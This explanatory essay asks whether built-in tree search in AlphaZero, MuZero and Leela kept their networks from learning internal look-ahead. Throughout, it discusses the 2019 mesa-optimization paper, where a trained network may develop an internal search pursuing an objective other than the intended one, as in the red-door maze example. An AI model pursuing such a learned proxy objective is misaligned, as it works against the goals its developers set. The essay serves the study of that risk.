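# Did built-in tree search keep game-playing networks from learning to look ahead?

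## Tree search, game-playing networks and learned look-ahead

Strong programs for chess, Go and similar board games usually have two parts. One is a search, which is hand-written code that tries out possible continuations from the current position. The other judges positions, and the search uses these judgements to estimate how promising each continuation is. In AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, the judgements come from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, set by training. Such networks now play good chess even with the search switched off, choosing a move directly from the position. One possible explanation is that they have learned to do some of the searching within their own weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggested that building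 search into a system might make it less likely that a network would learn to do this.

### The game as a tree

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and the players take turns, so every possible continuation from a position can be drawn as one branching diagram, called the game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each path ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Research on game-playing networks mostly counts one turn by one player as a move (chess players call this a "ply" or "half-move"), so White's move and Black's reply count as two moves, and the 3rd move is White's second turn.

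*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White has exactly one winning move. White moves the knight to g6, where a black pawn can take it, and taking it is Black's only reply. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Playing the rook to h4 first does not win; the move is checkmate only after the pawn has captured the knight. On the tree, the combination is a path three branches long.

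A player with the complete game tree could work out perfect play mechanically. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a method that starts where the games end and works backwards, assuming that White always picks the branch with the best result for White and Black picks the one with the worst for White. This rule is known as minimax. Applying it to the complete tree is feasible for tic-tac-toe, which according to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, has 5,478 legal positions and at most 362,880 different sequences of moves.

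Chess, by contrast, has too many continuations to search in full and too many positions to list with the right move beside each. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one turn by each side, and that a game lasts about forty turns a side. That makes about 10^120 continuations from the starting position. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. There are far fewer positions than continuations, since many different sequences of moves lead to the same position. Tromp arrived at the estimate in the title of *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* by sampling two million positions at random and working out which of them a real game could produce.

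Programs therefore stop the search early and estimate the value of the positions reached. Shannon's rough formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted the opponent's total, and made small corrections for weak pawns and the number of moves available. The program then applies minimax to these estimates as it would to real results. In Shannon's example, White has three moves. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1.

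The knight sacrifice shows why a program needs both search and evaluation. If the search stops after two moves and counts pieces, White has lost a knight and the sacrifice looks terrible, but searching one move deeper finds checkmate. Plaat explains more generally that evaluating a single position misses captures and other tactics in progress, which the search has to find, and that the search needs an evaluation because it can never reach the end of the tree.

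The number of positions grows quickly with depth, though. With 30 legal moves a turn, looking three moves ahead means 27,000 final positions, and looking six ahead means 729 million. A standard refinement, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches that cannot affect the answer. Plaat calculates that in the best case it needs to examine only about a thousand of a million final positions.

### Policy and value networks

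AlphaZero replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. The input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one marking the squares that hold white pawns, another the white knights, and so on. People speak of a "policy network" and a "value network", but in AlphaZero these are two output branches, or heads, of a single network. In the puzzle, a good policy puts most of its probability on the knight move, and a good value is close to 1 even though White has not yet won anything.

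A forward pass computes these outputs once. The numbers that encode the position enter the first layer of the network, each layer transforms them and passes the result to the next, and the last layer outputs the policy and the value. Networks of this kind have no loops, and a hard position gets exactly as much computation as an easy one. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million weights, so any computation about future moves has to happen within 15 steps. Playing by "raw policy" means choosing a move from a single forward pass, without search.

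In normal use, AlphaZero's network runs inside a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), hand-written code that grows a tree from the current position and calls the network on each new position it adds. The policy steers the search towards likely moves, the value scores the positions it reaches, and the program favours the move the search has visited most. This search is much more selective than alpha-beta search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for the 2016 champion program Stockfish, which used alpha-beta and a hand-written evaluation.

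AlphaZero's search needs the rules of chess to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without them. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained three connected functions. A representation function turns the observed board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and predicts the next hidden state. A prediction function predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. A hand-written tree search then runs over these hidden states, as AlphaZero's runs over real positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero's performance in chess.

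Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a free, open recreation of AlphaZero that volunteers have developed since 2018. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the same arrangement of network and search, with a few changes. The value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the body of the network is now a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Because the project publishes its networks, outside researchers can examine one without the search, as Jenner and colleagues did.

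Comparing such programs requires a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by d points, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 0.91. The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 100 points. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the scale in top-level chess, which is why a match without a loss can correspond to such a small gap. Only differences in rating are meaningful, and only within one pool of players, so a rating from games against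 people on a chess website is not on the same scale as one from matches between programs.

### Heuristics, look-ahead and search inside the network

Suppose we turn off the search and give the network the puzzle position, and a single forward pass puts most of the probability on the knight move. What did the network compute in that pass?

The network may have used heuristics, or rules of thumb about the present position. Training could have taught it to detect features that tend to accompany good knight sacrifices, such as a king with few escape squares or a rook with a clear path towards the king. If enough of these features were present, the network would rank the knight move first without representing a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, as a move that a network could favour purely because of how it looks on the board.

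Learned look-ahead is a stronger claim. It holds if some part of the network represents the rook's later move to h4 *and* that representation helps raise the probability of the knight move now. The second condition matters because a network could represent a likely future move without using it to choose the current one. Researchers can test this condition by removing the representation. If it contributed to the choice, the network should become less likely to sacrifice the knight.

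Even so, look-ahead in this sense might follow only one line of play, while learned search would have to compare several. In the puzzle, the network would have to represent the knight sacrifice and the mate it leads to, and an alternative, perhaps the immediate rook move with Black's best answer, then choose between them by judging where each leads. That would be a learned counterpart of what minimax and MCTS do in code. Jenner and colleagues use "search" only for this comparison of lines, and state that they looked for look-ahead along a single line and did not test for search.

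All of these computations can produce the same move, so a high score on chess puzzles cannot by itself show which one a network is using. A network might also combine them, relying on heuristics in quiet positions and looking ahead in sharp ones. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for some positions. Some cases are also hard to classify. If a network had stored an entire mating pattern from training, including the square where the rook ends up, it would represent a future move without having worked anything out, and it is not obvious what to call that.

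### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The safety interest in this question comes from a more general distinction between systems that search and systems that don't. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's mechanism, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably. Any searching was done by the person who designed it.

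Training a neural network is optimization in this sense. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step to improve the network's score on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. Sometimes the trained network might be an optimizer too, running its own search each time someone uses it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

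A chess network that runs on heuristics alone is not a mesa-optimizer. Neither is one that only looks ahead along a single line, since it has no alternatives to compare. A network that has learned to search comes much closer, and would qualify if it compared lines by an objective it represented internally, such as its own estimate of the chance of winning. AlphaZero as a whole does search, but its programmers wrote that search.

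When programmers write the search in code, people can read what it maximizes, limit how many positions it examines and record the lines it tries. If a network instead learns to search during training, nobody chooses the objective. Training selects whatever objective produces good results on the training examples, and it may differ from the intended one in ways those examples don't reveal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to head for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. They also worry that a search could appear where the programmers never intended one, and that the system could take extreme actions as a result.

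None of this makes a chess network dangerous, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues did not think any existing system contained a dangerous mesa-optimizer. They also acknowledged that they had assumed, but not shown, that a system with internal search would pursue a coherent objective. Chess is useful because the right answers are known in many positions and people already know how to write a search for it, so researchers have some idea of what to look for inside a network. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela could be used to study the risks of learned optimization on a small scale.

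A hand-written search does not make a system fully readable. Anyone can inspect AlphaZero's tree position by position, but the scores in it come from learned weights. MuZero's tree contains learned hidden states instead of board positions. A person could replay the tree's moves on a real board, but Schrittwieser and colleagues required the hidden states only to be useful for prediction, not to match the real positions. If a network has learned to look ahead within a forward pass, even a complete record of the outside search will omit that part of the planning.

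## The prediction that built-in search would reduce learned search

The prediction is one short paragraph at the end of the 2019 paper's list of features that might make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers could write the search themselves and have the network supply only the objective, the score that the search tries to maximize. They reason that the network needs to do less searching of its own when the hand-written search is stronger. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which they say "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers."

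This claim is cautious because it concerns only the benefit of learned search, meaning how much it would improve a network's training score, and a smaller benefit may still be enough for training to produce learned search. The claim also covers only built-in search that is relevant to the task. A later section of the paper again says only that hard-coding search could remove some of the incentives for mesa-optimization. It adds that programmers who write the search may also be able to train the objective directly, for instance by training a model to predict reward and giving its predictions to the search. The paper offers no guarantee, because such a model could still go wrong in situations unlike its training data.

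AlphaZero matches this description only in part. Its value head gives the search something to maximize, but its policy head proposes moves, and looking ahead is a good way to decide which moves to propose. Even the value head could benefit from some look-ahead, for instance when judging a position in the middle of a sacrifice.

Earlier in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues consider a chess program with no built-in search. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. They write that if a plain DQN could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. They imagined a DQN learning, unaided, an algorithm like that of TreeQN, a related model with a tree search built into the network. A reader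 commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper, pointed out that a DQN with unlimited size and training could store the best move for every position, so they added a footnote assuming reasonable limits on computation.

These two passages suggest that a network that has to play well alone should learn more search than one with a search attached. But they conflict on networks like AlphaZero's, which trains alongside a search and then plays good chess without it. The DQN argument implies that any network that plays chess well in a single forward pass plausibly contains some search, however it was trained, while the argument about hard-coded search implies that AlphaZero's network was less likely to learn any because search was already built in.

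### A model of where the searching happens

Hubinger and colleagues support the DQN argument with a small mathematical model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one move out of 32 takes five bits, because halving 32 five times leaves one.

They suppose that performing well takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from two places. Training can supply them by selecting weights that encode finely tuned heuristics. Or the trained network can supply them as it runs, by searching for a good action in the situation it faces. Developers usually spend far more computing power on training a network than on running it, which favours heuristics. Chess, Go and shogi seemed to be exceptions, because they branch so widely that most positions are new, and a search can work out an answer to a new position on the spot. The model expresses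 this as

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with f(x) no greater than P.

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimization, in bits, that training applies. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits of optimization that the trained network performs for itself in each situation.
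- f(x) is the number of bits training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.
- x* is the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible ("argmax" means the input that gives the maximum). The model assumes that training finds it.

Training uses f(x) bits to build the search, which leaves P − f(x) bits for heuristics. Each situation has a different policy, so training has to divide the remaining bits among the N situations. But the network can apply all x bits of the search to whichever situation it is in.

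As a made-up example, suppose P = 100,000, N = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x², so that each extra bit of search is harder to build than the one before. A network with no search gets 100 bits of heuristics in each situation. Ten bits of search would use 5,000 bits of training, or 5 per situation. The network would then have 95 bits of heuristics and 10 of search, for a total of 105. An eleventh bit would use another 1,050 bits of training, or 1.05 per situation, which is more than the one bit it adds, so x* = 10.

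With twice as many situations, x* doubles to 20. As N grows without limit, the heuristics term approaches zero, leaving only x. The paper therefore predicts that diverse environments will favour mesa-optimizers.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* describes this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that no two situations share a policy. A commenter on the paper observed that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. In chess, too, "Don't leave the queen undefended" is good advice in an enormous number of positions, so the relevant N must be far smaller than the number of legal positions.

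Another assumption is that f(x) doesn't depend on the environment, because search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter called this plainly false, because practical searches rely on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a set of linked points is hard in general but easy if the links all have a direction and never form a loop. One author conceded that f would vary somewhat, but thought environments would differ mainly in how much optimization they required. The commenter's intuition was the opposite. For chess, building an internal search would require learning what each move does to the board and how to judge the result, which the general idea of search doesn't provide.

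There is also a ceiling on x, which could be quite low for a network with 15 layers and no loops.

### Adding external search to the model

The model has no term for a search outside the network, so by itself it does not predict the effect of hard-coding one. The extension below does not appear in the 2019 paper.

Suppose the hand-written search contributes s bits in every situation. The simplest way to include it is to add it on:

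(P − f(x)) / N + x + s.

Since s does not depend on x, it does not affect which x is best. An external search worth 8 bits raises the total in the example from 105 to 113, but x* is still 10 and the learned search still adds 5 bits. The whole system plays better, and the network benefits just as much from learning search as before.

To get the 2019 prediction out of the model, we need a further premise about how the two searches interact. One possibility is that they do the same work, so that only the stronger one counts. Then max(x, s), the larger of the two, replaces x:

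(P − f(x)) / N + max(x, s).

With s = 8, a network that learns no search has a total of 108 bits, 100 from heuristics and 8 from external search. Learning 10 bits of search would bring the total to only 105, so x* falls to 0. With s = 4, learning no search gives 104 bits and learning 10 bits gives 105, so x* stays at 10, though the advantage of learning search has shrunk from 5 bits to 1. The switch comes at s = 5, when the external search is only half as strong as the learned search it displaces. It can displace a stronger search because it requires no training.

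Even with s = 4, a real training process might never reach x = 10. The network's first 4 bits of search would use up training effort but only duplicate the external search, and the total would not rise above its starting point until x passed about 5.5. Hubinger and colleagues note elsewhere that methods like gradient descent improve a network in small steps and may miss a good algorithm if the intermediate versions perform badly. An overlapping external search could make those intermediate versions perform badly.

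Alternatively, learned and external search might both help, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that a total of u = x + s bits of search is worth u − u²/40, for u up to 20. The first bit is then worth nearly a full bit of performance and the twentieth almost nothing. Without external search, x* is about 6.7. With s = 8 it falls to 4, so the network still learns search, but less of it. This reduction occurs only if the diminishing returns apply to search specifically. If they applied to the total including heuristics, external search wouldn't change the best x, but would reduce its lead over the alternatives.

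| How the two searches combine | x* with s = 0 | x* with s = 4 | x* with s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the stronger one counts | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| They add up, with diminishing returns | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4 |

It isn't obvious which row is closest to AlphaZero. A network that looks three moves ahead from the current position is probably duplicating what the tree search would soon find, which suggests overlap. But the search runs the network at every new position it adds to the tree. If the tree is ten moves deep and the network looks three moves further from the positions at its edge, the combined system looks thirteen moves ahead. The learned look-ahead then extends the search, and the first row may be more accurate.

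### Later comments on AlphaZero

A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* predicted that AlphaZero would still be very good at chess without its tree search, and argued that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play well without searching at all. A co-author replied that the network alone was still very good but, they believed, only at about the level of an International Master, one title below grandmaster. They thought it was unclear how much the policy network searched internally, but suspected that it did some searching and would have to do more to match AlphaZero with tree search. This co-author, at least, did not expect built-in search to eliminate learned search.

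The commenter thought that if a chess network did perform something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would probably replace the search with heuristics. Another participant replied with an invented game in which heuristics seem unable to replace search. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn the cryptographic function SHA-256 scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first bit of the scrambled string decides the winner. Changing one letter changes everything that follows, so rules of thumb are useless and a player has to try the sequences out. The commenter agreed, and limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks. Chess falls somewhere between this game and tasks where heuristics work well. Similar positions often call for similar moves, but shifting one pawn can ruin a combination.

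The DQN argument also has possible counterexamples in the programs, mentioned in the same discussion, that learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft without AlphaZero's kind of built-in search. One of them, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. In a February 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, guessed that it relied on a lot of heuristics and not very much search. If that guess is right, a network can become excellent at a complicated game with no built-in search and little learned search. But Hubinger stressed in the same interview that behaviour alone cannot show whether a network is searching.

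Hubinger also told AXRP that mesa-optimization might arise inside the networks of AlphaZero or MuZero, despite the search around them, if the hard-coded search was "not the sort of search which it really needs" for the problem. In the extended model, the learned and built-in searches would then do different things, so the built-in search would not displace the learned one. In chess, for example, AlphaZero's tree search can be slow to find a winning move that looks bad at first, such as a knight sacrifice, because the policy steers the search. A network that recognized where the sacrifice led would make up for this weakness.

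Later writers have questioned whether a network like this would learn a recognizable search under any conditions. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training programme, argues that a network with n layers and no loops could perform at most about n steps of tree search, and would probably do better by using heuristics. The result would be messier than a clean algorithm, more like the way a grandmaster with one second to move relies on habits formed by years of slower calculation. AlphaZero's networks could still contain parts of a shallow search, because each layer adds its results to a running record that later layers can read. Some layers might simulate a few moves and others evaluate them. On this view, strong play with the tree search switched off doesn't show that the network searches, since good heuristics could approximate a search's results.

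*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) is more sceptical. Like Jenner and colleagues, it uses "search" only for comparing several candidates. One argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. According to the essay, this argument is much weaker for networks that use a fixed amount of computation and whose training doesn't strongly favour short descriptions. If so, finding no search inside AlphaZero's network would be poor evidence for the 2019 prediction, because the network might not have learned to search even without the external search.

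### What "suppressed" could mean

The claim that built-in search suppressed learned look-ahead could mean at least three different things. All three are one step removed from the original prediction, which was about mesa-optimizers, but look-ahead is what researchers have so far been able to test for.

The prediction could be taken to mean that a network trained alongside a search learns no look-ahead at all, though Hubinger and colleagues never claimed anything this strong. A single convincing example of look-ahead in such a network would refute this claim. Failing to find one would prove much less, since the look-ahead might take a form that the researchers' methods can't detect.

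The prediction is that a network trained with built-in search learns less look-ahead than it would have without the search. In the extended model, this means that x* is lower with the external search than with s = 0. Examining a single network, however thoroughly, can't establish this. The obvious test is to train two networks of the same design, one with search and one without, and measure look-ahead in both by the same method. A fair comparison would be difficult because AlphaZero's search also chooses the moves in the games that the network learns from, so removing it changes the training data too. The network trained without search might also be worse at chess, and might look ahead less for that reason alone. Comparing the two networks at equal playing strength, as well as after equal amounts of training, would help separate the effect of playing strength from the effect of built-in search.

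**The search lowers the incentive to learn look-ahead, but other pressures outweigh it.** This interpretation is the closest to the 2019 paper, since a claim that one benefit decreases leaves room for others. It is also the hardest to test, because it is consistent with any amount of learned look-ahead. To make it testable, researchers would have to name the other pressures and vary them separately. They could, for example, change how many positions the search examines during training, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure whether learned look-ahead changes.

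Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that one tree-search procedure that works in every chess position is much simpler than a separate answer for each position. This is one reason a network might learn to search even when it has an external search, as long as it still has to propose good moves. A penalty on computing time would discourage learned search.

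Another possible explanation is the way training scores the network. The version of the model with max(x, s) assumes that training scores the network and the external search together, so the network's score doesn't improve when it repeats work the search has already done. If training scores the policy head on its own output instead, s drops out of the expression, and x* goes back to 10 however strong the external search is. AlphaZero trains its policy head in this second way, with the search's results as the targets.

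## How AlphaZero and MuZero train the network on the results of search

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. On every turn it runs a tree search and plays a move the search favoured. A separate process then adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the search results and the outcome of the game. DeepMind had already used nearly the same procedure in AlphaGo Zero, which plays only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe that program's search in detail in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and AlphaZero's version differs in only a few respects.

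### One search, step by step

Take the position with the knight sacrifice again. Suppose that a half-trained network gives a probability of 0.70 to the immediate rook move, 0.20 to the knight move, 0.10 to a quiet king move and nothing to the rest. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are made up.)

The search grows its tree through a series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. For every move a from a position s, the program keeps three numbers:

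- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy head gave the move.
- N(s, a) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations reached.

**Selection.** At each position on the way down, the simulation follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

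This is the PUCT formula, which Lc0's primer expands as "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees". Q measures how well the move has done so far. U is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The sum under the square root counts the visits to every move b from the position, so a move's bonus slowly grows while the search tries other moves. The move's own visit count is in the denominator, so the bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. The constant c_puct sets the weight of exploration relative to results. As visits accumulate, Q comes to matter more than the prior.

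With c_puct = 1.25, the position after 49 simulations might look like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to h4 | 0.70 | 36 | 0.10 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Knight to g6 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| King move | 0.10 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.175 | 0.255 |

The knight move has the highest total, so the next simulation follows it.

In the expansion step, the simulation reaches a new position, and the program adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy head gives the priors for the moves from that position, and the value head gives the position's value. If the game has ended at that position, AlphaZero uses the real result instead of the value head's output.

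In the backup step, the program passes this value back up the path. Every move on the path gains one visit and a new average, with the sign reversed on alternate turns because a good position for White is a bad one for Black. Suppose the 50th simulation follows the knight move, the forced capture and the rook move to checkmate, which is worth 1 to White. The knight move's average rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and its total to about 0.35, well ahead of the others, so the 51st simulation goes the same way. The average keeps rising as more simulations end in checkmate.

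AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per turn in training. Suppose the final visit counts are 40 for the rook move, 744 for the knight move and 16 for the king move.

In training, AlphaZero picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so it plays the knight move with probability 744/800, or 0.93. In matches, it plays the most-visited move. The randomness in training gives it a wider variety of positions to learn from. For the same reason, it mixes random noise into the priors at the root of each training search, so the search may find a good move that the policy had almost ruled out.

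### What the network learns from the search

After the search, the program saves the position together with each move's share of the visits, here π = (0.05, 0.93, 0.02). When the game ends it adds the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Later, the training process draws a batch of saved positions, runs the network on each and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the loss

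l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value head's prediction, v. If the network gave the puzzle position a value of 0.10 and White went on to win, the squared error is 0.81. To reduce it, the value head has to give a higher value to a position where the win depends on a sacrifice White has not yet made. The last term discourages large weights (θ is all the weights, and c is a small constant).

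The middle term is the policy loss. It is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the policy head's probabilities, p, and it is high when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. In the example it is

−(0.05 ln 0.70 + 0.93 ln 0.20 + 0.02 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.018 + 1.497 + 0.046 ≈ 1.56.

Nearly all of this comes from the knight move. Even a network that predicted the visit shares exactly would have a loss of about 0.30, because the search spread its visits over more than one move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains that the cross-entropy is the entropy of the target, which is this minimum loss, plus a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the target. Only the second term, about 1.3 here, can shrink with training.

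The policy head computes a raw score for each move, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p_a − π_a, which is 0.65 for the rook move, −0.73 for the knight move and 0.08 for the king move. Gradient descent steps against the slope, so it lowers the rook move's score and raises the knight move's.

AlphaZero repeats this over millions of games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, so most of the hardware produced training targets. The chess version played 44 million games and trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each.

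### No credit for mistakes that the search corrects

In the example, the network preferred the wrong move, but the search found the right one and the program would have played it. The policy loss is still 1.56, because it compares the raw policy with the search's result and is not reduced when the search corrects the network's error.

No gradient passes through the search, because the visit shares are fixed numbers by the time training uses them. A gradient describes how the loss would change if the weights changed slightly. Changing the weights would also have changed the search, since the search uses the network's outputs, but the gradient calculation ignores this and treats π and z as constants.

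If training instead scored the whole program on its final choice, with the knight move as the correct answer, the loss would be −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. The search would already have raised the move's probability from the network's 0.20 to 0.93, so training would do little to improve the network. Some systems train through their search in roughly this way, but AlphaZero does not.

The search therefore corrects the network's errors during play, and during training it supplies a target that trains the network to find the answer without searching. To match the target in the puzzle, the network has to favour the knight move in one forward pass. Representing the rook's later move to h4 would help it do so.

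The 2019 prediction that a stronger search leaves the network less searching to do fits only one role of search, correcting the network's errors during play. Search also supplies the network's training targets, and there a stronger search could make learned look-ahead more useful, because it finds longer combinations and the policy loss then penalizes the network for missing them. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about hard-coded search did not separate these two effects.

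AlphaGo Zero had one mechanism that rewarded the network and search jointly. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one, with both using search, and it took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent. Learning something the search already supplied would have helped a network little in this contest. But the contest only chose between networks that gradient descent had already produced, and AlphaZero replaced it with continual updates to a single network.

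Visit counts are also an imperfect training target for good play. Some visits are exploration, so the network is trained to predict the 16 visits to the king move even though the move is not a reasonable choice one time in fifty. Miłosz and colleagues call visit counts a "noisy proxy" for the move most likely to win when the network plays alone. They also point out that the training games are played with search, while the network alone is weaker and reaches different positions, for which its training prepared it less well.

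The policy target also doesn't reward look-ahead that goes beyond what the search found. If the 800 simulations had missed the mate and spent most of their visits on the rook move, a network that favoured the knight move would have been further from the target. This problem partly corrects itself, because once the network gives the knight move a high prior, later searches will examine it and find the mate. The value target can also help, because it comes from the result of the game, which reflects consequences the search didn't reach.

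Leela's networks learn from the same kind of target. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design Leela now uses, in which the policy head learns to predict how the engine distributed its simulations over the moves in self-play games. So the networks that researchers have examined for look-ahead were also trained with a penalty for missing what the search found.

### What MuZero changes

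MuZero keeps the search and the visit-count target but replaces the rules of the game with its three learned functions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write them as follows:

- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), where o₁ to o_t are the observations up to turn t and s⁰ is the first hidden state.
- Dynamics: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k), where a^k is a move and r^k is the reward that the function predicts for it, alongside the next hidden state.
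- Prediction: p^k, v^k = f(s^k), where p^k is the policy and v^k the value.

The search runs as before, except that each simulation calls g to reach a new state and f to evaluate it. MuZero uses the list of legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to predict illegal moves. Its version of PUCT increases the exploration constant slightly as visits accumulate, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

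Training has to teach all three functions, so it uses stretches of a game instead of single positions. MuZero picks a turn t from a saved game, computes the hidden state there, and then applies the dynamics function five times, feeding in the five moves that the players actually made. At each step it compares its predictions with what happened in the game. This is known as unrolling the model. The loss, equation 1 in the paper, can be written as

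L(t) = c‖θ‖² + Σ_(k=0 to 5) [ Policy(k) + Value(k) + Reward(k) ],

where k counts the moves after turn t. The three losses in the brackets have these roles:

- Policy(k) is the cross-entropy between the predicted policy, p^k, and the visit shares, π, from the search that MuZero ran on turn t + k.
- Value(k) compares the predicted value, v^k, with the value target, z. In board games z is the final result, as in AlphaZero.
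- Reward(k) compares the predicted reward, r^k, with the reward that the game gave. MuZero leaves this out for board games, which have no rewards before the end.

If the saved game contains the knight sacrifice, the target at k = 0 is the visit shares from White's search before the sacrifice. MuZero is then given the knight move and the capture. At k = 2, the target is the visit shares from White's next search, which should be almost entirely on the rook's move to h4. So MuZero has to predict the mating move from a hidden state that it computed before the sacrifice and updated twice.

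Gradients flow back through this chain, through the dynamics function and into the representation function, so they might encourage the first hidden state to include information useful two or more moves later. But this isn't the same as learning to look ahead when choosing a move, because training supplies the moves in between. The policy at k = 0 comes directly from s⁰, without using the dynamics function. To favour the knight move there, the network has to do any looking ahead inside h and f, just as AlphaZero's network has to do it inside a single forward pass.

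The unroll follows only the moves the players chose, and no gradient passes through the search that compared those moves with others. The visit shares used as targets are again stored numbers. In board games, MuZero trains on the latest million games, so the search behind a target may have used much older weights. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, runs new searches on old positions with the latest weights and uses them for 80 per cent of its policy targets. Training still treats these newer targets as constants.

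In Atari games, MuZero uses the results of search to train the value head as well as the policy head. Instead of waiting for the end of the game to compute the value target, it adds up the rewards from the next ten steps and the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber developed this approach independently of DeepMind in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and named it expert iteration. They call the tree search the expert and the network the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays games to produce a set of positions, the expert searches each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's results. The new apprentice then guides the search, making the expert stronger for the next round. They compare this to a person whose intuitions improve through repeated study and then suggest better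 lines, which lets the person analyse more deeply.

They tested it on Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Their first expert was a tree search without a neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose and another to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both mispredicted the expert's move about 47 per cent of the time, but the network trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points.

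Anthony and colleagues attribute this to how heavily training penalizes different mistakes. When two moves are about equally good, the search tends to divide its visits between them, so a network that prefers the wrong one is penalized only slightly and can concentrate on positions where the choice matters. The choice does matter in the knight example, where the visit-share loss is 1.56, almost as high as the loss of 1.61 (−ln 0.20) for predicting only the chosen move.

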